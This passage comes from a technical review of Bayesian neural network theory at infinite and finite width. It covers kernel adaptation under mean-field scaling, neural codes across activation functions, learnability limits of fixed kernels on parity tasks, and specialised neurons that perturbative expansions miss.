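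The same calculation shows that very large outputs come from unusual kernels even under the prior. With a fixed kernel, the negative log-probability per neuron of an output y would grow as y². In a linear network with one hidden layer, it grows only as |y|, because the weights can also enlarge the kernel. With L hidden layers, it grows as |y|^(2/(L+1)). Papagiannouli and colleagues drew ten million random networks at each of four widths from 32 to 256, and the frequencies of extreme outputs approached the predicted rates as the width increased.

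Their posterior experiment is harder to interpret. They sampled a ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons, trained on six points of a step function, and recorded its prediction at x = 5, well outside the data, where the theory and the fixed kernel disagree more. The predictions had mean 1.936 and standard deviation 0.187 under mean-field scaling, and mean 1.879 and standard deviation 1.977 under standard scaling. Most of the drop in standard deviation comes from the scaling itself, because 1.977 divided by √128 is 0.175. The means differ by 0.057. The samples confirm that predictions concentrate as the theorem requires, but they are weak evidence that a different kernel matters for this task.

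### How the neurons and the kernel determine each other

Finding the best kernel directly would mean searching over P-by-P matrices with a rarity penalty that usually has no closed form. Lauditi and colleagues instead describe the solution through the distribution of a single neuron. They also introduce a constant r, the strength of feature learning. They divide the output by r as well as by N, and set the noise variance to τ/(r²N). This has the same effect on the kernel as multiplying the labels by r, so the lazy regime returns as r goes to zero.

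Let z be the list of a neuron's inputs wᵢ·xₘ on the P training examples. Under the prior, z is Gaussian with covariance C, whose entries are xₘ·xₙ/d. For one hidden layer and σₐ² = 1, the solution satisfies three equations:

p(z) ∝ exp(−½ zᵀC⁻¹z) × exp{ ½ [v·φ(z)]² }

K = ⟨φ(z) φ(z)ᵀ⟩

v = r (K + τI)⁻¹ y

The first equation gives the posterior distribution of a neuron as its prior multiplied by a factor that depends on the data. The second averages over neurons to get the kernel. The third uses the kernel to calculate the vector v, which determines the factor in the first.

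We can interpret v through kernel regression, where (K + τI)⁻¹y equals the remaining training errors divided by τ. The factor therefore makes a neuron more probable if its activations correlate with the whole network's remaining errors. The sign doesn't matter, because the readout weight can be positive or negative. For a given readout weight a, the factor would be exp{a v·φ(z)}, and averaging this over a standard normal a produces the square. As the noise goes to zero, the errors vanish, but their ratio to τ stays finite.

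In the one-example network with r = 1, k = 3.54 gives v = 3/3.54 = 0.85. The factor is then exp(0.36w²), which raises the variance of w from 1 to 3.54, the same value of k we started with. Iterating from k = 1 fails because v = 3 makes the factor exp(4.5w²), which grows faster than the Gaussian prior falls, so there is no distribution to average over. Lauditi and colleagues instead alternate between finding the best reweighting for the current kernel and taking a small step that improves the kernel, and they estimate the averages by random sampling.

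The reweighting involves only the training inputs, so a neuron's input at a new point follows its prior distribution given z. Once the loop has converged, this determines the kernel between the new point and the training examples, and the usual regression formula then gives the prediction. The infinitely wide network is again a kernel machine, but its kernel depends on the labels.

The equations are a mean-field approximation, which becomes exact here because each neuron contributes only 1/N of the output. Dmitry and Lauren demonstrate this visually with a wide network that takes two-dimensional inputs. After training it, they trained 2,048 new neurons separately, each responding only to the trained network's fixed output. Together, the new neurons reproduced the original network's clover-shaped cloud of weights and had a similar loss. When the fixed output came from a network closer to a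 Gaussian process, the new neurons did not match the original ones, so that network was not self-consistent in this sense.

Deeper networks have one such loop per layer, and the layers are coupled. Each layer's kernel is the prior covariance for the neurons above it, and the factor that reweights its neurons depends on the layers above. For linear networks Lauditi and colleagues reduce all this to one equation. Let the inputs be orthogonal, so that C = I, and let y have length 1. The kernels change only along y, where the value in layer ℓ is

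c_ℓ = [1 + r² c_L/(τ + c_L)²]^ℓ

and c_L is the value in the last of the L hidden layers. With one layer and no noise this is c² − c = r², the one-example equation again. For r = 3 and two hidden layers, the kernel's value along the labels is 2.47 in the first layer and 6.11 in the second. Each layer multiplies it by the same factor, so the change is largest near the output. Langevin sampling of linear networks with 1,024 neurons per layer agreed with these predictions.

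### Comparisons with fixed kernels

Lauditi and colleagues then asked whether the adapted kernel predicts better than the prior kernel. Their main test used networks with 5,000 hidden neurons and r = 0.3 to distinguish aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. The adapted kernel had a lower test loss than the prior kernel for most training-set sizes, and the sampled networks closely matched the theory. The prior kernel did better for a narrow range of small training-set sizes, which they attribute to the network overfitting when it adapts to too few labels.

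The effect of a strength of r = 0.3 grows with the number of examples P, because it depends on r²|y|², and |y|² equals P for labels of ±1. In a noiseless linear network with orthogonal inputs, 10 examples would raise the kernel along the labels from 1 to 1.6, and 300 would raise it to 5.7. Real images are not orthogonal, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show why a value of r that is close to lazy for a small data set can be far from lazy for a larger one.

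The sampled networks also had the predicted kernels, in which images of the same class form clusters, and the predicted non-Gaussian distributions of neuron inputs. The comparison is less demanding for deep networks. For a ReLU network with five hidden layers and 1,000 images, the solver started from the sampled network's own kernels plus some noise and recovered kernels close to the sampled ones. This shows that the sampled kernels are near a stable solution of the equations, but not that the solution is unique or that the solver would have found it unaided. In the deep networks, increasing r aligned the last layer's kernel with the labels first and the earlier layers' kernels later.

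At finite width, the kernels and predictions fluctuate around their limits by about 1/√N. Lauditi and colleagues note that these fluctuations add variance, which raises the test loss. They also warn that once N is comparable to P, the kernels should be treated as random matrices whose eigenvalues differ substantially from their infinite-width values.

They contrast their results with earlier work in the proportional limit, including van Meegen and Sompolinsky's, in which the mean prediction was the same as in the lazy regime. The difference comes partly from noise and partly from the activation function. Under both theories, the label term cancels from the mean prediction of a linear network without noise. It does not cancel when there is noise, and it may not cancel in a nonlinear network.

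### The neural code depends on the activation function

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (*Nature Communications*, 2025) examine individual neurons, whereas the kernel equations describe the average neuron. They shrink the prior variance of the readout weights as the data set grows, setting σₐ² = 1/P for one hidden layer.

One of their examples, a linear network with 500 neurons fitting random ±1 labels for 500 orthogonal inputs, shows the effect of this extra step. The prior kernel has diagonal entries of 1. The label term in each kernel entry is about 0.002 under standard scaling and 0.04 under mean-field scaling with σₐ² = 1. In the second case, the posterior mean square of the readout weights grows as √P, which partly offsets the small output scale. With σₐ² = 1/500, the readout weights stay of order one, and the label term rises to about 1. Helias and colleagues describe this as the limit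 of very weak readout weights.

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky call the set of classes that activate a neuron its code. They compare three activation functions on a toy task in which orthogonal inputs are randomly assigned to three classes, containing a half, a quarter and a quarter of the examples. The networks have one output per class, with a high target for members of that class and a lower one for the rest. All three networks develop kernels with strong blocks for the classes, but the neurons that produce those blocks are very different.

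In linear networks the readout weights are Gaussian. Given its readout weights, a neuron's activation on each example is a multiple of the target plus random variation left over from the prior. Every neuron therefore responds to all the classes, and the strength of its response varies continuously from neuron to neuron. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky call this an analog code. The weights keep changing during sampling, so a neuron that responds strongly to one class now may respond weakly later.

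The sigmoidal networks use a smooth activation function that rises from 0 to 1. Their readout weights take only a few distinct values, and large groups of neurons share the same code, meaning the set of classes they respond to. In a network with 500 neurons and 500 examples, most neurons responded to exactly two of the three classes, and a small group responded to all three. The theory predicted these groups and their sizes. The codes also depend on the targets. When the lower target was 0.1 instead of 0.5, all six possible one-class and two-class codes appeared. Increasing the noise gradually weakens the codes, and they disappear above a critical noise level.

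In ReLU networks, a few neurons determine nearly all of the output. On the toy task, three neurons did this, one for each class, and the others hardly distinguished the classes. Each of the three has an activation and a readout weight of order √N. Their product is of order N, which cancels the factor 1/N in the output, so a single neuron can produce an output of order one.

Sigmoidal networks cannot rely on a few strong neurons in this way because the prior penalises that solution too heavily. A sigmoidal activation never exceeds 1, so a single neuron needs a readout weight of order N to produce an output of order one. The prior penalises the square of that weight, which makes the penalty about N times as large as when all the neurons contribute. A ReLU neuron can produce the same output by increasing both its input and readout weights, and the penalties for the concentrated and shared solutions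 are then of the same order. Which solution the posterior favours depends on the details, and van Meegen and Sompolinsky find that it favours a few strong neurons.

In both kinds of nonlinear network, the neurons of a single hidden layer kept their codes throughout sampling. Swapping the roles of two neurons gives another solution that is equally probable under the posterior, but the sampler does not cross the improbable region between the two solutions. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking. It does not bias the predictions, because the swapped networks compute the same function. With two hidden layers, individual neurons in the first layer of a sigmoidal network switched codes during sampling, although the overall set of codes stayed the same. In ReLU networks, the codes were fixed in both layers.

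Researchers had not reported these codes before. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky think this is most likely because the weight penalty must depend on the size of the data set, and few people train networks that way. The injected noise is not essential, because training without it also produced redundant or sparse codes.

### Codes that do and do not generalise

The class labels in the toy task are random, so its codes reflect only the training labels. To test whether codes carry over to new inputs, van Meegen and Sompolinsky trained networks on 100 images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2. The linear network had two hidden layers and the nonlinear ones had one, each with 100 neurons. All three codes appeared again and largely persisted on test images. The networks had lower test errors than the corresponding Gaussian processes.

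Most of this improvement came from lower variance in the predictions. The expected squared error of one sampled network is the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance, and mean-field scaling makes the variance negligible. In the linear network, the lower variance accounted for the whole gain, since the mean prediction was the same as in the lazy regime. In the sigmoidal network, the mean prediction was also slightly better. Averaging the predictions of many lazy networks would therefore have given most of the benefit without any feature learning.

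Natural images were harder. With 100 images from three CIFAR-10 classes, a sigmoidal network developed a clear code on the training images, but the code disappeared on test images and the test error was high. A larger network, with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and all 50,000 training images, reached 45% accuracy on the ten classes, compared with 10% for guessing. Its codes carried over to test images to varying degrees. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky suggest that good generalisation may require deeper nonlinear networks or more structure in the architecture.

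## Which functions each infinite-width limit can learn from limited data

How much a network gains by adapting its kernel depends on the target function. Some targets are easy for a small network to compute, but a fixed kernel needs an enormous number of examples to learn them. The lazy and mean-field limits differ far more on these targets than on small image data sets.

### What a fixed kernel can learn from P examples

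*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) measures success by learnability. For a target function with mean square 1, learnability is the average over inputs of the target times the prediction. It equals 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one unrelated to the target. The expected squared error is at least (1 − learnability)².

Take a complete set of orthogonal targets, meaning functions whose pairwise products average to zero, and add up their learnabilities for one set of training inputs. With the kernel regression formula, the sum collapses to

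total learnability = tr[K(K + λI)⁻¹] ≤ P

because each of the P eigenvalues s of K contributes s/(s + λ), which never exceeds 1. A kernel can therefore do better on some targets only by doing worse on others. The derivation uses the same K for every target, so it covers the lazy regime but not a network whose kernel depends on the labels.

The prior kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angles between them. It therefore stays the same if we rotate all the inputs together, and it cannot give one coordinate more weight than another. There are about d^m/m! independent polynomials of degree m in d variables, and such a kernel must spread its P units of learnability over all of them.

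*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) makes this precise for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions. With appreciably fewer than d^m examples, a rotation-invariant kernel can fit at most the part of the target that a polynomial of degree m − 1 captures. The function x₁³ − 3x₁ depends on a single coordinate, but in 100 dimensions such a kernel needs on the order of a million examples to do better than a constant prediction. Extra depth doesn't help, because the kernels of deep fully connected networks are rotation-invariant too. *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions* (2021) proves a similar limit for a wide range of input distributions.

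A simulation by Ghorbani and colleagues shows that models linearised around random hidden weights lack neurons aligned with the target. The target was the sum of xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ over all coordinates, in 30 and 50 dimensions. The linearised models predicted it no better than a constant did. The researchers then used their knowledge of the target to point each hidden neuron along a coordinate axis, and fitted only the readout weights. The error fell well below that of the constant prediction.

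With the prior kernel, parities are harder to learn than low-degree polynomials. Suppose each input is a string of d bits with values ±1, all strings are equally likely, and the target is the product of k chosen bits. The kernel treats all choices of k bits alike, so each of these parities has a learnability of at most P divided by the number of such choices. Reducing the squared error to 0.25 requires a learnability of at least one half, compared with an error of 1 for always predicting zero.

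This argument is useless for the parity of all d bits, since there is only one. Simon and colleagues use an extra fact about fully connected kernels: among parities of an odd number of bits, those with more bits are never easier. If d is odd, the full parity is therefore the hardest of 2^(d−1) functions. (This step relies on an approximate formula for learnability, which agreed well with their experiments.)

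The table below lists the bounds for d = 21. The last column gives the number of examples after which there is less than a 0.1% chance that any wrong candidate still fits all the labels.

| Bits in the parity | Candidates | Fixed kernel needs at least | Enough to identify the parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,330 | 665 | 21 |
| 5 | 20,349 | 10,175 | 25 |
| 9 | 293,930 | 146,965 | 29 |
| 21 | 1,048,576 (all odd sizes) | 524,288 | 30 |

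For the full parity, the kernel needs a quarter of all possible inputs as examples. The numbers in the last column are small because each example rules out about half of the wrong candidates, but they don't measure computing time. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) gives the number of examples needed as roughly k log d. For methods that tolerate noisy labels, however, the computation is believed to grow as d^(ck) for some constant c, which is not much better than trying every subset.

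A kernel without rotation symmetry could favour the right bits, but someone would have to know them beforehand. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) constructs input distributions under which gradient descent on a two-layer network learns sparse parities, while methods with fixed features can't learn them efficiently. According to *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021), Daniely and Malach's lower bound covers any kernel method whose dimension and norm are polynomial in d. Such a method has a hinge loss of at least 1/3 on this problem, while always predicting zero gives a loss of 1.

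### The prior cost of a target

Vaintrob and Hänni ask which targets the mean-field limit can learn. Their inputs are again d-bit strings, all equally likely, and the target y takes values between −1 and 1. Draw a network of width N from the prior under mean-field scaling, and let L be its mean squared error over all 2^d inputs. The reduced entropy of the target at accuracy ε is

s(y, ε) = lim sup −(1/N) ln Prob(L ≤ ε) as N → ∞

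This quantity is the prior penalty per neuron for coming close to the target. For illustration, the penalty in the one-example network is 1.91 per neuron for an output of exactly 3, and 1.49 if a squared error of up to 0.25 is allowed, although that network's label of 3 lies outside the range allowed here.

Vaintrob and Hänni compare reduced entropy to description length. Every target has finite reduced entropy, because a network with about 2^d neurons can memorise the output for every input. The important distinction is whether reduced entropy grows exponentially or only polynomially with d. Under standard scaling, the same definition could not rank targets. The probability of coming close to any function that the prior kernel can represent tends to a positive constant as N grows, so the negative log-probability per neuron goes to zero.

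Their main theorem fixes the depth and considers a family of targets, one for each d. "Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of d. The following statements are equivalent:

- The infinitely wide network learns the target from a polynomial number of random examples.
- A network of some polynomial width does so.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target with small error.
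- The reduced entropy is polynomial.

Here "learns" means that a network drawn from the posterior has a small expected error over all inputs, including those outside the training data. The powers of d may differ between the statements.

The full parity satisfies the third condition. It depends only on the sum of the bits, so about d steep sigmoidal neurons, each switching on at a different value of the sum, can reproduce it. The theorem implies that the mean-field posterior learns the full parity from polynomially many examples, while the prior kernel needs exponentially many. The theorem does not give the actual number of examples for d = 21.

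### Widening a network by cloning

Suppose a small network of width W computes the target. To show that the reduced entropy is low, Vaintrob and Hänni build wide networks that imitate the small one and estimate how probable these wide networks are under the prior.

Replacing each neuron with m clones increases the width from W to N = Wm. With one hidden layer, every clone keeps the original's input and readout weights, so the average over neurons doesn't change. In deeper networks, where the sum over hidden neurons is divided by the square root of the width, each weight between hidden layers is also divided by √m. Each clone then receives m equal contributions from each group of clones in the layer below. The greater width and the smaller weights each scale these contributions by 1/√m, so their sum equals the original neuron's input.

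Exact copies have probability zero, so the construction allows a tolerance ρ. For each neuron it constrains at most about d + W + 1 numbers, which are its weights from the input, the combined weight from each group of clones below, and its readout weight. All its other weights stay random. They do little harm because they only respond to differences between clones of the same neuron, and those differences are small. The cost per neuron is about

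(d + W + 1) ln(1/ρ)

plus a term for the size of the original weights. With d = 21, W = 100 and ρ = 0.001, the first part is about 840, whether the wide network has a million neurons or a billion. Errors multiply from layer to layer, so a deeper network needs a smaller ρ, but only the logarithm of ρ enters the cost.

### Narrowing a network by subsampling

The reverse construction starts from the infinitely wide network after learning. Its neurons behave as independent draws from the learned distribution that the mean-field equations determine. With one hidden layer, we can sample some of these neurons and average their contributions. If each contributes at most 1 in absolute value and d = 21, then about 4,000 neurons keep the output within 0.1 of the original on all two million inputs at once, with 99% probability. The required number grows only in proportion to d, although the number of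 inputs doubles with every extra bit.

In a deeper network, a sampled neuron takes its input from infinitely many neurons in the layer below, but only a few of those remain. We need new weights that give it nearly the same input from those few. Vaintrob and Hänni do this by splitting the possible input patterns into the eigenvectors of the lower layer's kernel, taken over all 2^d inputs. With a bounded, suitably normalised activation function, the eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so at most 1/λ₀ of them exceed a cutoff λ₀.

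The new weights reproduce the sampled neuron's pattern along the few directions above the cutoff, which the paper calls active. Along the many "lazy" directions below it, the construction replaces the neuron's pattern with a fresh draw from the prior. Setting the lazy part to zero would not work under mean-field scaling. Each lazy direction contributes little to a neuron's input, but together they can make up a substantial share of it, so removing them would change the neuron's activation.

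A short lemma shows why fresh noise is good enough. Consider any quantity that depends on the neuron's lazy part at p inputs and changes no faster than they do. Replacing the lazy part with prior noise changes its average by at most

p √λ₀ c

where c measures how strongly the data push on the neuron in the lazy directions. Low reduced entropy keeps c polynomial, so a polynomially small cutoff makes the change negligible while keeping the number of active directions polynomial.

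The resulting network has polynomial width and agrees with the infinitely wide one to within a chosen tolerance at every input, which is stronger than a similar average error. The construction also makes the contrast between lazy and feature-learning networks more precise. Under mean-field scaling, the data determine a limited number of directions and leave the rest close to the prior, whereas every direction is lazy under standard scaling.

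### Why a low cost means few examples

The posterior in the theorem weights each network by exp(−NβL̂), where L̂ is the mean squared error on the training examples and β is a constant that does not depend on N. Using this tempered posterior is equivalent to assuming label noise of variance P/(2Nβ), which has the 1/N dependence that mean-field scaling requires.

If the prior gives probability e^(−NC) to networks with training error at most e₀, then the average training error under the posterior is at most e₀ + C/β. With C = 100 and β = 10,000, this average exceeds e₀ by at most 0.01. Cloning a small network that computes the target gives a suitable C.

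A low training error could still come from memorising the examples. Subsampling rules this out by showing that the learned function is close to some network of polynomial size. Networks of this size represent few enough distinguishable functions that, after polynomially many examples, training error and population error are nearly equal for all of them.

The converse proof shows that learnable targets have low reduced entropy. A network with about P neurons can memorise P examples, and cloning it shows that the negative log prior probability of fitting them is at most polynomial per neuron. The posterior therefore differs from the prior by only a polynomial amount per neuron. If networks drawn from the posterior are usually accurate on all inputs, such networks cannot be much rarer under the prior than this difference allows.

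### How far the theorem reaches

Vaintrob and Hänni describe the theorem as a sanity check on the mean-field limit. It shows that an infinitely wide network cannot learn functions from limited data that no reasonably sized network could compute. They also note that a polynomial-size network is roughly a polynomial-size Boolean circuit, but only as motivation, since their constructions do not preserve depth.

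The equivalence connects infinite width with polynomial width but does not cover finite widths that grow faster than any polynomial. Covering them would require showing that averages over neurons fluctuate little enough on all 2^d inputs at once, which is left to a companion paper.

Depth is a more serious practical limit because the exponents in the bounds grow in proportion to the number of layers. For example, a bound of d^(2L) with d = 21 is about 190,000 for two layers of weights and about 3 × 10²⁶ for ten. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that their constants are practical at any depth.

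The learner also needs a suitable β, which in the proof depends on the cost of the target. Someone who does not know that cost would have to tune β, for example on held-out data.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any training algorithm reaches the posterior. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a network with one hidden layer can express the full parity, but gradient methods fail to learn it even at moderate d. For a parity of k bits, *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) cites a result by Barak and colleagues that stochastic gradient descent succeeds with about d^(k+1) examples. A fixed kernel needs at least about d^k/(2·k!), so for uniformly distributed inputs this result doesn't establish that gradient descent needs fewer examples than the kernel. The theorem compares two Bayesian posteriors,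 and the difference between trained networks could be much smaller.

The assumption of bounded activations excludes ReLU. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky found that a few ReLU neurons can produce nearly all of a network's output, and a random subsample would probably miss them. Vaintrob regards specialised neurons as outside the theory even in moderately wide networks with bounded activations. Mean-field calculations assume that many interchangeable neurons share each role, so they may fail when a computation depends on only one or a few neurons.

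## A few specialised neurons: the finite-width effect that expansions miss

A network can also fit a difficult target by changing a few neurons drastically and leaving the rest near the prior. Under standard scaling, this specialised state can hold nearly all the posterior probability in a network with a thousand neurons, yet it contributes nothing to any term of an expansion in 1/N. It disappears as the width grows with the data set fixed, so it doesn't contradict the infinite-width theorems.

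### Good predictions as a rare event

In *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, Rubin and colleagues estimate how much data a network needs before it specialises. They start with networks drawn from the prior. For a target y with mean square 1, the alignment A of a single network is its learnability, the average of its output times the target over all inputs. The mean squared error is at least (1 − A)², so an accurate network must have an alignment close to 1. Hardly any networks drawn from the prior have such an alignment.

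As before, conditioning on data can raise an event's probability by at most a factor of 1/Z, where Z is the average likelihood under the prior. The average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average, so Z is at least e^(−kP/(2κ)), where k is the mean squared difference between the labels and the outputs of prior networks. Together these give

ln Prob(A ≥ α | data) ≤ kP/(2κ) − E, with E = −ln Prob(A ≥ α) under the prior

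The posterior therefore contains practically no well-aligned networks unless P is at least about 2κE/k. For one hidden layer of error-function neurons and noiseless labels, k is 1.46, so with κ = 1 the network needs at least 1.37E examples.

The bound holds for any width or architecture, but it becomes useless as the noise goes to zero, because the required number of examples also goes to zero. Rubin and colleagues conjecture that κ should stay at order one in that case, since the parts of the target that a kernel cannot resolve act like noise. They leave the proof to future work.

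### The price of specialising

The remaining problem is to find E. Take Gaussian inputs and a target that is a degree-m polynomial in a single direction, such as y = (z³ − 3z)/√6 with z = w*·x and w* a unit vector. For given hidden weights, the alignment is Gaussian with mean zero, and its variance V is the average of y(x)K(x, x′)y(x′) over independent pairs of inputs. The negative log-probability of reaching A = 1 is therefore about 1/(2V), plus the negative log-probability of any change to the hidden layer.

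If the hidden layer stays lazy, V is of order d^(−m) because the prior kernel is spread over all polynomials of degree m. The cost is then of order d^m.

Alternatively, M neurons can turn towards w*. Under the prior, the overlap w·w* has variance 1/d, so an overlap of 1 costs d/2 per neuron. The activations of these neurons are correlated with the target, but the output still carries the factor 1/√N. To bring the alignment up to 1, each specialised neuron needs a readout weight of order √N/M, which costs about N/M for all of them together. Without constant factors, the total is

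cost = Md + N/M

Increasing the number of specialised neurons makes the first term larger and the second smaller. The total is smallest at M = √(N/d), where it is of order √(Nd) and no longer depends on the degree of the polynomial.

There is also a collective alternative, in which every neuron increases its variance along w* by a factor D. This is kernel adaptation without specialisation. It costs ND + (d/D)^m, which is smallest at a value of order (Nd)^(m/(m+1)). For a cubic target in 50 dimensions, the three costs are:

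| State of the hidden layer | Cost | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | d³ | 125,000 | 125,000 |
| All neurons adapt slightly | (Nd)^(3/4) | 3,300 | 19,000 |
| A few neurons specialise | √(Nd) | 224 | 707 |

At N = 1,000, the best number of specialised neurons is √20, or between four and five. The penalty for having them grows with width, while the penalty for the lazy state stays the same. The lazy state has the lowest penalty only when N exceeds about d⁵, which is roughly 3 × 10⁸ for d = 50.

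The missing constants matter, however. For error-function neurons, we can restore them by calculating how strongly each neuron correlates with the target. A neuron with overlap 1 has an average product with the target of only 0.08. Increasing the overlap to √3 raises this product to 0.18 and lowers the total cost. The best solution at N = 1,000 then has about 15 specialised neurons and a cost of 2,200, compared with 132,000 for the lazy state. With κ = 1, the bound converts these costs to roughly 3,000 and 180,000 examples. Specialisation still has a much lower cost at this width, but the width at which the lazy state's cost becomes lower falls from 3 × 10⁸ to about four million.

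If the data set is fixed, specialised neurons fade long before that width. P must grow in proportion to √(Nd) to sustain them, so they fade once N exceeds a value of order P²/d. In the example with constants, 3,000 examples are just enough at N = 1,000, but a network with 10,000 neurons would need about 9,400. With only 3,000, the wider network would fall back to the lazy state, whose alignment with this target is about 0.01, and would predict much worse than the narrower one.

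If N, P and d all grow in proportion, √(Nd) grows at the same rate as P, so specialisation can survive in the limit. But the number of specialised neurons stays finite, so they become a vanishing fraction of the layer. Examining only the typical neuron would not reveal them, even though they supply the part of the output that matters.

### From a bound to measurements

The inequality for the posterior is rigorous, but the table's estimates of E are not. Rubin and colleagues obtain them by comparing a few candidate patterns, replacing fluctuating kernels with their averages and using rules of thumb for how features pass from layer to layer. A pattern they did not consider might give a lower value, so the estimates are closer to upper bounds on E, whereas a guaranteed minimum for P would require a lower bound. For one hidden layer, they also compute E numerically from one-dimensional integrals,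 without choosing a pattern in advance. Neither method proves that a network will learn once it has enough examples.

Rubin and colleagues tested the predictions with Langevin sampling of error-function networks on the cubic target. When they increased N and d together at κ = 1, the number of examples needed grew in proportion to d, as the predicted √(Nd) scaling implies. In the conference version, the lines fitted to theory and experiment have slopes of 42 and 24 examples per input coordinate. They counted the target as learned at an alignment of 0.1, which still leaves a squared error of at least 0.81, so the agreement concerns the onset of learning.

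The neurons' overlaps with w* are more direct evidence. In networks with N = d = 40 and 1,600 examples, their distribution had separate peaks away from zero, and the numerical theory matched its shape. Rubin and colleagues then increased the width at d = 40, with the same number of examples and κ = 0.25. As √(N/d) rose from 1 to 4, the average number of specialised neurons grew roughly linearly, from about two to about seven.

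They counted every neuron whose overlap exceeded three prior standard deviations. In a layer of 640 neurons, one or two would pass that test by chance, so some of the increase may be spurious. The experiment supports the predicted growth of M with width, but it doesn't test the return to the lazy state, because 640 is well below the several thousand neurons at which specialisation should begin to fade in this set-up.

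### Other activation functions, architectures and scalings

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky found that ReLU neurons can also specialise by growing very large. For a two-bit parity task with noisy inputs, Rubin and colleagues find that a few ReLU neurons with large weights incur about the same penalty, √(Nd), as a larger group with moderate weights, so the scaling argument does not determine which solution occurs. The sampled networks had a few large neurons, whose size grew with width as (N/d)^(1/4).

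With two hidden layers, of widths N₁ and N₂, neurons in either layer can specialise. Some first-layer neurons can align with w*, while every second-layer neuron shifts slightly towards the cubic target. This carries a penalty of about (N₁N₂d)^(1/3). Alternatively, the first layer can stay lazy while some second-layer neurons specialise on the linear function w*·x, with a penalty of √(N₂d). Only the first penalty depends on N₁, so widening the first layer should eventually make it lazy and shift specialisation to the second. Sampled networks with N₂ = d = 10 showed this change.

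The argument also applies to a small attention layer with H heads and a context of L tokens. For a cubic target, the lazy cost is Ld³ and the specialised cost is √(HLd³). In sampled networks with two heads, the alignment curves for different context lengths nearly coincided when plotted against P/√(Ld³).

Under mean-field scaling, each neuron contributes less to the output, and the penalty for having M specialised neurons becomes Md + N²/M. This is smallest at M = N/√d, or about one neuron in seven at d = 50, where it is N√d. The penalty for staying lazy is now Nd^m. Both penalties grow in proportion to N, so extra width never favours the lazy state. At fixed noise, this network needs more data than one with standard scaling. If the noise instead shrinks as 1/N, the estimated number of examples needed falls to about √d. At d = 50 that is seven, too few to identify a direction in 50 dimensions.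 Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting can make their bound vacuous in this case.

### A second minimum far from the lazy one

Looking at a single neuron shows why perturbation theory misses specialisation. Suppose we condition the prior on good alignment with the cubic target. The negative log probability of a neuron's overlap u = w·w* is then approximately

(d/2) { u² − c [u²/(3 + 2u²)]³ }

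apart from a constant. The first term is the prior penalty, and the second is the reward for correlating with the target. The coefficient c grows with the alignment we demand.

When c is below 64, the only minimum is at u = 0. Above 64, two more minima appear, at overlaps of equal size and opposite sign. At c = 81, all three are equally deep, and the new ones lie at u = ±√3, which for d = 50 is twelve prior standard deviations from zero. A barrier of height 0.19d, or 9.4 for d = 50, separates neighbouring minima, so overlaps at its top are about 12,000 times less probable than those at the minima.

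Some neurons can specialise even if the minima aren't equally deep. In a network with 15 specialised neurons out of 1,000, the outer minima are higher than the central one by roughly ln(1,000/15), or about 4. Small changes in depth can considerably change the number of specialised neurons.

An expansion around the lazy solution describes neurons near u = 0. At a typical prior overlap of 0.14, the reward changes the expression in braces by only about 0.1%, even at c = 81, and the curvature at zero does not depend on c. A calculation based on the shape of the central minimum therefore does not reveal that another minimum has become equally deep.

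The same is true of the whole network. As explained earlier, a distant group of networks can hold most of the posterior and still contribute nothing to a series in 1/N. For a fixed data set, the probability of the specialised state relative to the lazy one behaves like

e^(G − C√(Nd))

where G is its advantage in fitting the data and C is a positive constant. The penalty grows as √N instead of N because so few neurons move, which is why a moderate data set can pay for it. At N = 1,000 and d = 50, even C = 1 gives a prior factor of e^(−224), or about 10^(−97), which is smaller than the thirty-second power of 1/N. But if G is 300, the specialised state is overwhelmingly more probable.

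Physicists call such contributions non-perturbative. A standard example is a quantum particle tunnelling between two valleys. The tunnelling rate is an exponential of −1/ħ times a constant, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, so an expansion in powers of ħ around one valley misses it. To calculate the rate, physicists use a separate solution of the equations, called an instanton, that connects the valleys. Calculating the effect of specialisation also requires explicitly including a distant solution. The comparison is loose, though, because an instanton describes a passage between two states, while the question here is how much probability each state holds.

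Because of the barrier, a Langevin sampler that starts from the prior may stay in the lazy state long after the specialised one has become more probable. Its measurements will look stable, which can mislead an experimenter. Specialisation is one possible explanation for the sudden drop in error that Baglioni and colleagues found in deep ReLU networks.

### A first-order transition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, followed these minima in the posterior itself. Their target has an easy linear part and a harder cubic part:

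y = z + ε(z³ − 3z), with z = w*·x and ε = −0.3

Each neuron responds to the errors that remain after averaging over the whole network. The strength of this response is proportional to

P²σ_a²/(κ²Nd)

and specialised neurons appear when this combination reaches about 30.2. Solving for the number of examples gives P ≈ 5.5 κ√(Nd)/σ_a. The calculation starts from the posterior instead of the prior, but it arrives at the same dependence on √(Nd).

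Before the transition, the overlaps have a Gaussian distribution around zero, somewhat wider than under the prior, which reflects gradual kernel adaptation. At the transition, new minima near u = ±1 become as deep as the central one, and the distribution becomes a mixture of separate groups. With still more data or less noise, the central group disappears and all the neurons specialise.

Physicists call a transition first-order when two distinct states become equally favourable, as with water and steam at the boiling point. The mixed phase resembles vapour under compression, which condenses into droplets a little at a time because condensation lowers the pressure. In the network, the first neurons to specialise reduce the remaining errors, which makes specialising less favourable for the others. The minima therefore stay equally deep over a range of data sizes, while the share of specialised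 neurons gradually grows.

The transition becomes sharp only in a particular limit. In their experiments, Rubin and colleagues multiply the width N and the amount of data P by b, multiply the input dimension d by √b, and divide the readout variance σ_a² by √b, keeping the noise fixed. This limit uses elements of mean-field scaling, and the readout variance is already small at the start, at 8/N, or about 0.011 for N = 700.

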